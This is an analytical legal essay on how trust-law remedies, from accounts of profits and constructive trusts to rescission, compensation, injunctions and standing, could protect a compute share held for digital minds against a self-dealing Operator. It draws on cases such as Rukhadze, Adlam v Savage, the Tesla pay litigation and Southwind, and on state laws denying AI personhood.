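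Elected officials have most reason to please voters. Congress did not make all Native Americans citizens until 1924, 11 years after the Truckee case began. The Banabans numbered only about 2,000 in 1975 and had no vote in Australia or New Zealand, whose farmers wanted cheap fertiliser. Digital minds would probably start with no votes. Royster describes a 1985 case about federal coal leases next to the Northern Cheyenne reservation, in which the government argued that the national interest in coal weakened its duty to the tribe. The court thought the duty mattered even more when political pressure favoured the other side.

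People without political power do not always lose. Federal officials demanded more irrigation water for the reservation in the 1930s and tried to reopen the decree in 1973. But by then the lake had fallen more than 70 feet since 1906, and the farmers' rights were secure.

The case for balancing is strongest when a legislature decides the size of the share, because it has to consider everyone who needs power. It is much weaker once the legislature has chosen 20 MW and the Agency only administers it. If the Agency could weigh the claims again every winter, its customers would have a new chance each year to take some of the share. The statute could still provide for emergencies, for example by letting hospitals borrow from the share for a few days and requiring the Agency to return the energy later.

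Even a strict duty on the Agency would not bind the legislature that created it. Royster notes that tribes can enforce the federal trust duty against government agencies, but cannot use it to stop Congress from changing the law. Unless a constitution protected the share, a later legislature could reduce it to 10 MW, and digital minds could not vote against the change.

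## Could a trustee be made to hand over what it gained from diverted compute?

The Agency gained nothing from its conflict, but the Operator profited from the share in both versions of the invented example. If a court applied the no-profit rule to the Operator, it could order disgorgement, also called an account of profits, which makes a trustee hand over its gain even if the beneficiary lost nothing.

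### Working out the gain

The court would start with the $80 million that the Operator's customers paid for work done on 5 MW of the share. It would then ask whether that money came from the Operator's position as trustee. It plainly did, because the Operator controlled the 5 MW only as trustee. A trustee hands over its net profit, not its revenue, so the court would next deduct the Operator's own costs of $15 million and the rent it paid. That leaves $15 million in version A and $35 million in version B. The court would then decide whether to let the Operator keep part of the profit as an allowance for its work and skill.

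In *Boardman v Phipps*, a family trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries bought shares in a company that the trust partly owned. The High Court judge in *Phipps v Boardman* found that they had the opportunity only because they acted for the trustees, and held that the shares belonged to the trust. The House of Lords upheld the result. As in *Regal*, it did not matter whether the trust could have made the profit itself, though LawProf's *Boardman v Phipps* notes that a court may make an allowance for expenses and work. Mondaq's *Fiduciary Duty and Profits* says that the duty applies even when the fiduciary acted in good faith and the trust also gained. By analogy, an Operator that honestly paid the full market rent would still have to hand over its $15 million.

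### Profits that the trustee could have made honestly

The Operator could reply that it gained nothing by using the share. It might have rented 5 MW from another data centre for the same $50 million, served the same customers and made the same $15 million.

The UK Supreme Court rejected a defence of this kind in *Rukhadze* in March 2025. Three senior men in a business that recovered assets for clients had taken an opportunity for themselves. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits*, they made a net profit of about $179 million, and the trial judge let them keep 25% as an allowance, leaving about $134 million to hand over. A later ruling changed the value of one asset, and the judge's final order capped the total at $129,576,750 plus interest, according to the Court of Appeal judgment published by The National Archives.

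The three men argued that a fiduciary should not have to hand over a profit it could have made without breaching its duty. All seven justices dismissed the appeal, but they gave four sets of reasons.

Lord Briggs, with whom three other judges agreed, treated the duty to account as independent of any other wrong. The duty exists to deter disloyalty, and it deters best when the fiduciary cannot escape it. Macfarlanes' *Supreme Court affirms test for account of profits* quotes his view that the proposed defence would water down "the simple duty not to go there at all" without consent. He thought the allowance gave enough protection against harsh results.

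Lord Burrows did regard the account of profits as a remedy for a wrong, but he saw good reasons of principle and policy for ignoring what profits the fiduciary might have made lawfully, and he would not overrule *Boardman*. Lady Rose thought the men were really complaining that their formal roles, adopted for tax or similar reasons, did not match how they did business. She pointed out that Parliament had restated directors' duties in 2006 without relaxing them, and she would leave any change to Parliament.

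Lord Leggatt's reasoning would help the Operator most. He held that a profit must result from the breach, and that the three men would have made no profit without it. On this basis, an Operator that could prove another data centre had 5 MW free at $50 million might argue that its breach earned it nothing in version A and only $20 million in version B. The majority's rule suits the share better, because the share could not easily check such a claim.

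Resigning would not necessarily protect the Operator either. Lord Briggs said that a fiduciary must account for profits made after leaving the position if those profits came from the position. If the Operator found a large customer while managing the share, resigned and then signed the contract, it might still owe the profit.

### *Adlam v Savage*

Other people's property may also help to produce the profit, as it did in *Rae Beverly Adlam v John Tionga Savage & Ors* (2016), a New Zealand Court of Appeal case about two geothermal power stations on Māori land. Rae Adlam was a trustee of the Bath Trust, which owned the land where both stations stood. She kept the fees and royalties due to the trust from the first station, NZ$2.44 million after tax. For the second, she set up a company that leased land from the Bath Trust and the neighbouring Farm Trust, whose well supplied the geothermal energy.

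When another trustee asked in September 2005 whether they needed legal advice on the lease, Ms Adlam said it was unnecessary "unless there is no trust in what I say". Nine days later she signed an agreement that let her sell shares in the company and buy them back once the station was finished. She had not told the meeting about these terms. In 2010 she bought the shares back and sold them for around NZ$40 million, a profit of NZ$11.2 million.

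Ms Adlam admitted that she had breached her duty to the Bath Trust. But she had never been a trustee of the Farm Trust, which had not brought a proper claim against her. An accountant who gave evidence for her attributed 85% of the contribution to the Farm land and 15% to the Bath land. On those figures she would have owed the Bath Trust only NZ$1.68 million of the profit.

The Māori Land Court did not accept this evidence and ordered her to hand over the whole NZ$11.2 million. It refused her any allowance, citing the "blatant breach", the sums involved and how long the owners had gone without their money. The Māori Appellate Court (2015) sent the case back, holding that the Bath Trust could recover only the part of the profit that came from its own property.

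The Court of Appeal of New Zealand restored the original order. Without the breach there would have been no lease, and therefore no power station and no profit. The judges held that this link was enough to support the order, regardless of whose land had contributed. In *Rae Beverly Adlam v John Tionga Savage* (2017), the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused a further appeal because Adlam had given no convincing reason to keep any of the profit.

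*Correlativity is Not Causation* (Hursthouse, 2020) criticises this reasoning because the Farm Trust might later prove its own claim. The same test would then entitle it to the same NZ$11.2 million, and Ms Adlam might have to pay twice. The two trusts had agreed to share the money, but the Court of Appeal said the agreement did not affect her liability. The Operator could face this problem if it combined power from one trust with chips from another. Under *Adlam*, the first trust to sue could take the whole profit, and a court would have to decide later what the other could claim.

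The Bath Trust found collecting the money much harder than winning the order. *Rae Beverley Adlam loses new appeal* (Olley, 2018) reported that it had received nothing by May 2018. SunLive's *Sell your mansion to pay your $10m debt* reported that it had received NZ$4.7 million of about NZ$15 million by March 2023, though vLex's *Doney v Adlam* records that Ms Adlam put the figure higher. A judge then let the trustees force the sale of two properties worth NZ$4 million to NZ$5 million, less than half of what she still owed. Her lawyer said she could not account for much of the money because of poor records.

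### Owning the profit instead of being owed it

A beneficiary is safer if it owns the profit than if the trustee owes it the money. In English law, a trustee holds an unauthorised profit on constructive trust, a trust the law imposes regardless of what the trustee intended. Lord Briggs explained in *Rukhadze* that the profit belongs to the beneficiary from the moment the trustee makes it.

This matters most if the trustee becomes insolvent. Suppose the Operator fails with $60 million in assets, including the $15 million profit from version A, which it kept in a separate account. It owes its other creditors $285 million. If the share is only a creditor for the $15 million, the total debt is $300 million, each creditor gets 20 cents in the dollar, and the share receives $3 million. If the $15 million belongs to the share, the share receives the full amount, and the other creditors divide the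 remaining $45 million, getting about 16 cents in the dollar.

If the Operator had used the $15 million profit to buy stock now worth $40 million, a constructive trust would entitle the digital minds' share to the $40 million investment. If the stock had fallen to $5 million, the share could still recover the full $15 million from the Operator.

The other creditors could object that they did nothing wrong and lose money because of a claim they may not have known about. The usual answer is that the profit never belonged to the Operator, so its creditors had no right to it. This answer is more persuasive in version B, where the Operator kept rent it should have paid, than in version A, where the whole profit came from the Operator's customers.

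Courts elsewhere do not always go this far. Hursthouse describes an account of profits in New Zealand as a personal order, which makes the trustee pay but does not by itself give the beneficiary ownership of any property. Even a constructive trust helps little if the Operator has spent the money on wages and electricity, because nothing is left to own. If the Operator mixed the money with its own, it would have to show which part was which, and whatever it could not separate would belong to the share.

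### Choosing between the gain and the loss

Equitable compensation covers the beneficiary's loss, whereas an account of profits covers the trustee's gain. The two remedies give different results in the Operator's case, assuming the court makes no allowance.

| Amounts for one year | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The share's loss | none | $20 million |
| The Operator's gain | $15 million | $35 million |
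| What the share has after compensation, including rent | $50 million | $50 million |
| What the Operator keeps after compensation | $15 million | $15 million |
| What the share has after taking the gain, including rent | $65 million | $65 million |
| What the Operator keeps after handing over the gain | nothing | nothing |

Compensation gives version B the same outcome as version A, because the Operator pays the missing rent but keeps the profit it would have made at the market rate. Under an account of profits, the Operator must give up that profit too.

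The share can't recover both the Operator's gain and its own loss. In version B, $20 million of the Operator's $35 million gain is the rent it failed to pay. If the Operator paid the $35 million and another $20 million for the share's loss, it would pay the same rent twice. The two remedies also rest on opposite views of the lease. Hursthouse explains that a beneficiary who takes the profits treats the trustee as having earned them on the beneficiary's behalf, while one who claims damages rejects what the trustee did.

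The claimants in *Rukhadze* chose the profits, but a fiduciary's gain is not always larger than the claimant's loss. If the Operator in version B had charged its customers $20 million less, its gain would have been only $15 million, and claiming the share's $20 million loss would recover more. Whoever acted for the share would therefore need to see the Operator's accounts before choosing which to claim. The duty to account helps because it requires a fiduciary to reveal its profit as well as pay it over.

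### Why handing back the profit may not deter

Lord Briggs thinks the main deterrent is that a fiduciary will inevitably have to account for its profit. In practice, though, a trustee has to hand over the profit only if someone finds out about it.

Suppose someone discovers one diversion in four. In version B the Operator would keep its $35 million three times out of four and hand it back the fourth time, so its expected gain from each attempt would be $26.25 million. A 25% allowance like the one in *Rukhadze* would raise this to about $28.4 million, because the Operator would keep $8.75 million even when caught. Interest, legal costs and the risk of losing its position would reduce the expected gain, but might not remove it.

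To make the expected gain zero, a court would have to charge the Operator $140 million, four times its profit, when it was caught. An account of profits cannot do this. Hursthouse cites the long-settled rule that nobody has to account for more than they received. In *Adlam*, the Court of Appeal of New Zealand described the remedy's purpose as "restitutionary not penal", and checked its order by asking whether it would take any profit that Ms Adlam had made legitimately.

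A court would need a separate power to punish, and legal systems differ on whether judges have one. In *Harris v Digital Pulse* (2003), an Australian appeal court overturned punitive damages against two employees who had diverted their employer's business. Many American states allow punitive damages against trustees for fraud or malice. Legislatures can also fix a multiple in advance, as American competition law does by giving victims three times their loss. Even if the Operator had to pay three times its profit, or $105 million, it could still expect to gain $8.75 million from each diversion.

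The multiple should also depend on how well the trustee hid what it did. If the Operator leased the 5 MW openly, as it might in version A, nobody would have to discover the lease, and a fourfold payment would punish the Operator for concealment that did not happen.

Better detection would make smaller payments sufficient. If outside monitoring caught nine diversions in ten and the Operator had to hand back only its profit, it would still expect to gain $3.5 million. Raising the payment to about $39 million would remove that gain. Meters could provide this level of detection for compute that the Operator took secretly, but not for a low rent.

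### Gains from a trained model

The Operator's customers paid a definite price for its services. A court would find it much harder to value the gain if the Operator had used the diverted compute to train its own AI model.

Suppose the training takes 219,000 MWh, of which 43,800 MWh comes from the share and the rest from the Operator's own capacity. The Operator pays the share nothing, and the model earns $200 million after costs. The Operator's gain could be the $50 million in rent it avoided, or it could be $40 million, a fifth of the earnings, because the share supplied a fifth of the energy. If the Operator could not have finished the model without the share's compute, its gain could also be the whole $200 million.

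*Adlam* gives some support for the largest figure, because Ms Adlam had to hand over a profit that depended partly on land outside the Bath Trust. But that land belonged to someone else, whereas the Operator itself would have supplied the data, its engineers' work and four-fifths of the energy. The Māori Land Court judge accepted that a trustee may keep profits she is entitled to on her own account, but required her to prove which those were.

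The Māori Appellate Court described how the High Court of Australia handled a similar problem in *Warman International v Dwyer* (1995), where the defendant had taken business goodwill. The High Court limited the account of profits to two years and attributed later profits to the defendant's own efforts. It also said that courts will not normally divide profits unless the parties had already agreed to share them, but will make an allowance for skill, expertise and expenses.

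On that approach, a court would probably start with the full $200 million and make the Operator justify any reduction. If the model earned $90 million in its first year, $70 million in its second and $40 million in its third, a two-year limit would reduce the figure to $160 million before any allowance. Dividing the profit by energy is less precise than it looks, because a fifth of the energy need not produce a fifth of the value. The last part of the training might have made the model good enough to sell.

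Whoever sues for the share might prefer to claim the model itself under a constructive trust. The Operator would then have to delete its copies or stop using them, since it could otherwise hand over one copy and keep earning money from another. But if the model was a digital mind, a court that treated it as property would be giving one digital mind to the others. It would make more sense to take the profits and treat the model as a possible beneficiary.

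### A market lead and benefits to other people

The diverted compute might also let the Operator release its model six months before its competitors and sign customers to five-year contracts. Courts sometimes make a fiduciary hand over indirect gains like these after a serious breach. The Māori Appellate Court cites *CMS Dolphin v Simonet* (2001), in which an English judge held a fiduciary liable for profits on later contracts that might not have been won without the opportunities or cash flow from the contracts he took unlawfully. By analogy, the Operator might owe profits from customers it won through its early release. The link to the breach would weaken with time, because customers who renewed after five years might do so for the quality of the service.

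Some gains never reach the trustee. If the Agency spread 5 MW of the share across ten million residents, as in the earlier example, it would have no profit to hand over. The residents would have used the electricity without knowing where it came from, and English law generally makes recipients of trust property personally liable only if they knew enough about the breach. Even if the residents were liable, each would owe only the $5 they gained.

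The Operator could similarly pass on its gain by cutting its prices. Every dollar its customers saved would reduce the profit it had to hand over, but not the share's loss. The share would then have to claim compensation from the trustee. If the Agency had to pay $50 million for a year's use of the 5 MW, it could recover this by adding $5 to each resident's bill.

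## Can a transfer of compute or energy be undone or compensated?

Taking the Operator's profit does not give digital minds back the compute they lost, and money helps them only if someone will sell them more compute. When compute is scarce, whoever acts for the share would usually rather have the capacity itself. A court could provide it by rescinding the transaction, which means undoing it and having each side return what it received. This works well for a house, but nobody can return electricity that a server has already used.

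### Setting aside a three-year lease after one year

Suppose the Operator leases 5 MW of the share to itself for three years, a total of 131,400 MWh. It pays version B's low rent of $30 million a year, all $90 million in advance, when the market rent is $50 million a year. If a court sets the lease aside after one year, the Operator can still give back the remaining 87,600 MWh, but the court would have to put a price on the 43,800 MWh already used.

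| Period | What the Operator gives back | What the share gives back |
|---|---|---|
| The year already used | $50 million, the market value of 43,800 MWh | $30 million in rent |
| The two years left | the right to 87,600 MWh | $60 million in advance rent |

After these sums are offset, the share would pay the Operator $40 million and get its 5 MW back. If the court also ordered the Operator to hand over the $15 million it would have earned even at the market rent, the share would pay only $25 million.

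English courts have long used money in this way. In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate* (1878), a syndicate bought the lease of a Caribbean island with phosphate deposits for £55,000. It then formed a company, which bought the lease for £110,000 and did not know the earlier price. Although the company had already dug up and sold some of the phosphate when it sued, the House of Lords let it return the island and recover its money. Lord Blackburn explained that a court does not have to restore the parties exactly to where they started, because it can order each side to account for profits and allow for deterioration.

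The House of Lords took the same approach in *Spence v Crawford* (1939), in which a man sold his shares in a company after the buyer misled him about its finances. Lord Wright said the court should aim at "what is practically just", and that it will go further to undo a deal when the defendant was dishonest. On that view, a judge would try harder to undo the lease if the Operator had hidden its $70 million customer than if it had made an honest mistake about the rent.

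Some adjustments would be harder for compute than for an island. The chips would come back a year older, and the court could make the Operator pay for the wear. But if a new generation of chips had cut the market rent of the old ones to $35 million a year, the Operator would probably not owe the share for that fall, because it would have happened anyway. If the Operator had spent $6 million on cooling that added $4 million to the value of the capacity, the court would probably make the share pay the Operator $4 million.

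### Keeping the deal, or waiting too long

A beneficiary who knows the facts and knows she could undo the deal loses the right to undo it if she chooses to keep the deal. Lawyers call this affirmation. If a digital mind learned of the low rent and then asked for its share of the money, the Operator would argue that the mind had affirmed the lease. One mind's choice should not bind the other 99, because any beneficiary can challenge a self-dealing transaction. The Operator could not affirm the lease on their behalf either, since it would be approving its own breach.

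Delay can also defeat a claim, so a beneficiary cannot wait for years to see which way prices move. In *Erlanger*, Lord Cairns dissented because he thought the company had waited too long, given how quickly the value of a mine can change. The market for compute might change faster.

Courts normally ask what the beneficiary knew and could have done, so a mind that did not exist yet, or that the Operator had paused, could hardly have delayed. However, courts also consider what other people have done in the meantime, and ten years of new contracts and building work would make the lease harder to undo even if the mind were blameless. In *Kusabs*, the New Zealand court gave the difficulty of unwinding an old lease as one reason for refusing a remedy. For Māori land trusts, *Fenwick v Naera* means that a court can refuse rescission even when a beneficiary has done nothing to lose it.

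### A hospital that knew nothing

Suppose the Operator sublet 2 MW of the 5 MW to a hospital during the first year, for the rest of the lease, at $18 million a year. The hospital did not know the Operator was dealing with itself. English law protects a buyer who pays for property and takes legal title without notice that the seller is breaking a trust. By analogy, the hospital would keep its 2 MW, or 35,040 MWh over the two remaining years, and the Operator would return the other 3 MW, or 52,560 MWh, to the share.

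The share could take the Operator's place as the hospital's landlord and collect its rent of $18 million a year. At the market rate, 2 MW would rent for $20 million a year, so the Operator would owe the share the $2 million difference each year. Edelman's argument that a trustee's lease to itself is void would probably not hurt the hospital, because the Operator, as trustee, still had legal title to the capacity and could give the hospital a valid right to use it.

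The hospital would have weaker protection if it had bought a computing service instead of a lease. A service contract normally gives the customer a claim against the company that signed it, not a right in the machines, so the hospital might have to seek damages from the Operator. A judge would still be unlikely to cut the hospital off immediately, and could give it several months to move.

Notice matters as much as the type of contract. If the hospital's lawyers had read the trust deed and seen who signed the lease for each side, the hospital could not claim to be innocent. A public register of the share's capacity would make innocent tenants rarer, because anyone who checked it would know to ask whether the Operator had permission to sublet.

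### Elon Musk's Tesla pay

A court can also refuse rescission because the defendant has given something that nobody can return. The Delaware Supreme Court refused it for this reason in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), the largest recent dispute over the remedy.

In 2018 Tesla's board and shareholders approved a pay plan for Elon Musk, the carmaker's chief executive. It gave him no guaranteed salary but offered share options in 12 instalments, each covering 1% of Tesla's shares. To earn an instalment, Musk had to raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $100 billion for the first to $650 billion for the last, and meet a revenue or earnings target. A shareholder sued 11 weeks after the vote. By January 2023 Musk had earned every option.

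The trial court, Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled for the shareholder in 2024. It found that Musk had controlled the negotiations although he held only 21.9% of the votes, that the directors had not proved the plan fair, and that Tesla had misled its shareholders before they voted. The judge thought the plan was easy to undo because Musk had not exercised any of the options and no outsider had acquired rights in them. She answered the objection that he would have worked for six years without pay by pointing out that his existing Tesla shares had gained tens of billions of dollars in value.

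On 19 December 2025 the state's Supreme Court reversed the remedy. The five justices had differing views on whether anyone had breached a duty, so they decided only whether rescission was proper. They held that rescission requires restoring both sides substantially to their earlier positions, which was impossible because no court could give Musk back six years of work. The rise in the value of his existing shares did not count as compensation, because Tesla had not promised it in exchange for the work.

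The justices also held that the trial judge had wrongly put the burden of proof on the directors. She had said that she could not reduce the plan to a fair size because the directors had not shown what a fair size was, but the justices replied that the person who wants a remedy must prove that it is available. The shareholder received $1. He had abandoned his other requests, including one to cancel only the first three instalments, and had never asked for Musk's gains, which a court can take without returning both sides to their original positions.

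The decision has taken effect. Tesla's *Registration Statement on Form S-8* covers 303,960,630 shares and records that on 21 April 2026 Musk signed an agreement on exercising the options. Citizen Digital's *Tesla advances huge payout to Musk after litigation delays* valued the package at more than $110 billion. The Korean broadcaster SBS News' *머스크, 테슬라 스톡옵션 행사해 의결권 20% 확보*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Musk exercised all the options on 16 June 2026 but cannot sell the shares until January 2028.

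An English court might have found a middle course. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music* (1985), the Court of Appeal set aside a young singer's contracts with his managers, although both sides had already performed them. The managers had to account for their profits, but the court let them keep reasonable pay for their work. The Delaware justices did not rule out something similar. They objected to undoing everything and paying Musk nothing, but said the trial judge could have devised a different remedy or a narrower rescission.

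The Operator's lease differs from Musk's plan because the Operator's customers paid it for the first year's work. A closer match to Musk's plan would be a promise to let the Operator keep 4 MW of the share permanently if it enlarged the share from 20 MW to 40 MW within six years. Once the Operator had finished the building work, a court that followed Delaware might refuse to cancel the promise. Whoever sued for the share should therefore bring evidence of what the building work was worth, and ask for a smaller correction in case the court refused to undo the whole deal.

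The share's own finances could also prevent rescission. The Delaware Supreme Court cited *Ravenswood*, an earlier case about executives' options, in which rescission failed because the company could not afford to repay the executives. If the share had already spent the Operator's $60 million of advance rent, it might face the same objection. It could answer that the two remaining years would rent for $100 million on the open market, and ask to repay the Operator out of that income.

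### Paying for the loss

If the lease ran its full three years before anyone sued, there would be nothing left to return, but equitable compensation could be claimed for the share's loss.

The House of Lords considered which losses a trustee must compensate for in *Target Holdings v Redferns* (1995), an English mortgage case. Solicitors held a lender's money on trust and paid it out before they had the mortgage documents. The documents arrived later, but the property turned out to be worth far less than the loan. The court held that the solicitors would owe nothing for the shortfall if the lender would have made the same loan anyway.

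The UK Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *AIB Group v Mark Redler* (2014). A bank lent £3.3 million on a house and told its solicitors to pay off an existing mortgage first. The solicitors paid about £300,000 too little, so the older lender kept a prior claim on the house. When the borrowers defaulted, the bank demanded about £2.5 million from the solicitors, nearly everything it had lost. It recovered about £274,000, because it would have lost the rest even if the solicitors had followed its instructions.

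Both cases concerned careless solicitors, not disloyal trustees, but the Operator would certainly cite them. It might claim that it would have left the 5 MW idle without the lease, earning the share nothing, and that the lease therefore gained the share $30 million a year. If a court accepted that, a trustee could reduce what it owed by showing how badly it would otherwise have managed the property.

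Courts assess the loss at the date of the trial and with hindsight, which can greatly change the result. Suppose that when the Operator signed the lease, everyone expected the market rent to stay at $50 million a year, which made the expected loss $60 million over three years. If the rent actually rose to $70 million in the second year and $90 million in the third, the capacity was worth $210 million. The share received $90 million, so it lost $120 million. Hindsight can also help the trustee. If the rent instead fell to $30 million and then $10 million, the capacity was worth the same $90 million that the Operator paid, so the share lost nothing.

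### *Southwind v. Canada*

The leading recent case on what a fiduciary should have done is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Southwind v. Canada* (2021), which concerns land that a government flooded to generate electricity. In 1929 Canada, Ontario and Manitoba completed a dam to supply power to Winnipeg, under a plan to raise Lac Seul, a lake in northern Ontario, by ten feet. The water permanently covered almost a fifth of the best land on the Lac Seul First Nation's reserve, and destroyed homes, wild rice fields, gardens and graves. Canada knew from the start that this would happen, but it did not get the First Nation's consent, pay compensation or obtain the legal authority it needed.

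The First Nation submitted a claim in 1985 and went to court in 1991. The trial judge found a breach of duty and awarded C$30 million for all its losses. He valued the flooded land as if Canada had lawfully expropriated it, and left out its value for producing electricity. Expropriation law often ignores value that comes only from the project for which the government takes the land, so that owners cannot charge the government extra for needing their particular plot.

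The Supreme Court set the award aside by eight votes to one and sent the case back for a new assessment. It held that the judge had asked what Canada would probably have done, when he should have asked what Canada ought to have done as a fiduciary. Canada had a duty to protect the First Nation's interest in its land, which included negotiating a price that reflected the land's value to the power project. The First Nation had lost the opportunity to make that deal. The court also held that the land's most valuable use did not have to be foreseeable when the breach occurred.

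A loyal trustee would have looked for a good use or a good tenant for the capacity, which answers the Operator's claim that it would have left the capacity idle. The same standard affects which price to use. At $50 per MWh for electricity alone, 43,800 MWh would cost about $2.2 million, but the same supply was worth $50 million as working compute. An Operator that had taken the share's power for its own servers might offer the lower figure, arguing that the share had lost only electricity. By analogy with *Southwind*, the court should ask what a loyal trustee could have charged a data centre that needed the power. The analogy is limited because the judges tied their reasoning closely to the Crown's special duty to Indigenous peoples and to the importance of reserve land.

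The Supreme Court said that compensation is the preferred remedy only when a court cannot restore the property itself. Restoring the land would mean lowering the lake. York University's *Southwind v Canada* (2021), a commentary on the case, notes that the reservoir still generates substantial power. If cities come to depend on the share's electricity, the share could be just as hard to return.

### Losses that money may not repair

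Suppose the missing 5 MW was the entire supply for 25 of the 100 minds, at 200 kW each, and the Operator paused those 25 for a year. One could argue that they lost nothing lasting. A paused mind does not suffer or grow old, and if it later gets the year back, it may live as long in total as it would have otherwise. If its speed rises with its power, an extra 200 kW for one year would let it live two years in one and catch up.

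That argument depends on the mind getting the compute back and on its circumstances staying the same in the meantime. During the pause, its contracts may expire, its skills may go out of date, and minds it knew may change or disappear. If it receives money instead of compute, it also has to find a seller. If the Operator deleted the mind to free storage, no later compensation could benefit it.

It is less clear who has lost anything if the Operator's lease prevented another 25 minds from being created. Many philosophers think that failing to create someone harms nobody, while others count the absence of good lives as a loss even though no one suffers it. A court might not have to choose between these views, because compensation for breach of a continuing trust normally goes back into the trust fund. The money would restore the fund, but it would pay to run whichever minds existed by then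 rather than the 25 that were never created.

The share could also lose influence. Suppose it starts with 20 MW out of 100, and the site's users vote on new grid connections in proportion to their capacity. Over four years the other users double their capacity from 80 MW to 160 MW, but the share cannot expand because the Operator has taken its income. It would then have 20 MW out of 180, or about 11% of the votes, instead of the 20% it would have kept by doubling too. A court could award the price of another 20 MW, but the other users might already have used their votes to take the best connections, and could refuse to sell.

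The directors in the Tesla case argued that Tesla could not return to its bargaining position of 2018, when a plan then valued at $2.3 billion was enough to secure ten years of Musk's work. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this picture was incomplete and relied mainly on Musk's unpaid work. A judge may be reluctant to decide a case on bargaining power because it is hard to measure.

### Stopping the transfer, or returning compute in kind

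An injunction, a court order that forbids someone to act, could prevent these losses if it came before the transfer. Before granting a temporary injunction, an English court first asks whether there is a serious case to try. It then asks whether money would be an adequate remedy later, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. The case for an order is good when compute is scarce, because used energy could not be recovered and money might not buy a replacement.

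The person who asks for the injunction must usually promise to pay the other side's losses if the claim fails. If the injunction delayed the version A lease for six months and the Operator then won, it could claim about $7.5 million in lost profit. Few people could risk that for somebody else's benefit, so the trust's terms should say that any such payment will come from the share. The court could reduce the loss by letting an outside company rent the 5 MW from month to month until the trial.

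Prompt court orders matter because a lawsuit can take longer than the deal. The Tesla shareholder sued within weeks, but Musk had earned all his options a year before the trial court ruled. If a court had suspended the plan in 2018, Musk could hardly have complained later that he had worked in reliance on it. But an injunction is useless if nobody hears about the lease until the Operator has used the power. The trust's terms could require the Operator to announce any dealing with the share 60 days in advance.

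Once the energy is gone, the Operator could replace it from its own 80 MW. *Re Massingberd's Settlement* (1890) is a precedent for replacing trust property in kind. The trustees had sold government stock to make a loan that the trust did not allow. The borrower repaid the loan in full, but the stock had risen in price by then, and the court made the trustees replace the stock. By analogy, the Operator could supply 43,800 MWh by giving the share an extra 5 MW for a year, or 10 MW for six months.

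The court would have to decide whether the Operator owed energy or computation. If new chips did twice as much work per MWh, 21,900 MWh would replace all the computation that the minds had missed. That would give a paused mind back its lost experience, but restoring its position among rivals who had also bought the new chips would take the full 43,800 MWh, used on the new chips.

Judges sometimes refuse to order a business to do something over a long period because they do not want to supervise it. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords declined, partly for this reason, to make a supermarket stay open. An order to supply 5 MW is easier to check, since a meter shows whether the Operator has obeyed. The Operator's contracts with its customers are a bigger obstacle. If it had promised all 80 MW to customers, some of which might be hospitals, it could obey the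 court only by breaking those contracts. The trust's terms could avoid this by requiring the Operator to keep part of its own capacity on contracts that it can end at short notice.

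## Who could bring the trustee to court, and what could the court supervise?

A court would make the Operator return compute or hand over a profit only if someone with standing, the right to sue, asked it to. The beneficiary of a family trust has standing, but no digital mind does today. Unless someone else could act as enforcer, with a right to sue the trustee where no beneficiary can, nobody could in practice hold the Operator to its duties.

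### Why a private trust needs someone to enforce it

The rule goes back to *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804). Ann Cracherode had left the remainder of her estate to the bishop, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The phrase was too broad for the gift to be charitable, and her relatives claimed the money. Sir William Grant ruled for them because a court must be able to order a trustee to perform the trust in somebody's favour. If no court could control what the bishop did with the money, he would in effect own it, and he had never claimed it for himself. Lord Eldon upheld the decision the next year.

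*Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952) applied the same rule to a more serious project. Viscount Astor had put nearly all the shares in the company that owned the *Observer* newspaper into a trust for purposes such as promoting good understanding between nations and preserving the independence of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh held the trust invalid, partly because its purposes were vague and partly because nobody could have enforced them.

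When a trust fails like this, the property normally goes back to the settlor. If the Operator created the 20 MW share out of its own 100 MW and named digital minds as the only beneficiaries, a court that followed these cases would return the share to the Operator. The Operator could therefore take credit for the gift for years and then ask a court to declare the trust void.

Like digital minds, unborn grandchildren are not legal persons, yet trusts for them are valid. The Uniform Trust Code accepts a beneficiary who can be identified "now or in the future", and lets a court appoint someone to represent an unborn individual. But the code defines a beneficiary as a person, and a digital mind might run for decades without becoming one, whereas a grandchild will become one at birth.

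### States that have ruled out AI personhood

Four American states have made this harder by enacting laws that deny AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the first three laws to 2022 (Idaho), 2023 (North Dakota) and 2024 (Utah). It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the state had already enacted it in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in Tennessee's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type. The law firm Orrick dates the change to 23 April.

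Utah's law is the most explicit about courts. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The definition of a governmental entity, reproduced by Counsel Stack (2026), begins with "a court", so a Utah judge could not develop the law case by case, as judges once did for trusts. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional. That case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review, which also notes that none of these laws has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science.

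Other states have so far failed to pass similar bills. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Missouri's bills died when the legislature adjourned, according to the tracker ungovr. The Regulatory Review listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington as pending in June. A Kentucky legislator has requested a bill for 2027, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

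The Ohio bill poses the greatest risk to the share. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, AI systems could not own or control property of any kind, and all assets "associated with an AI system" would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If the Operator ran the digital minds, it could argue that the 20 MW was associated with them and so belonged to the Operator. The wording allows this argument, though a court might reply that the bill concerns property an AI system seems to hold for itself, such as a bank account, and that a trustee already owns the share subject to its duties.

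The other laws are less of an obstacle than they might seem, because a state can refuse to treat something as a person and still let a human enforce a trust for its benefit. Utah's list also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, yet people in Utah can still leave money in trust for a pet.

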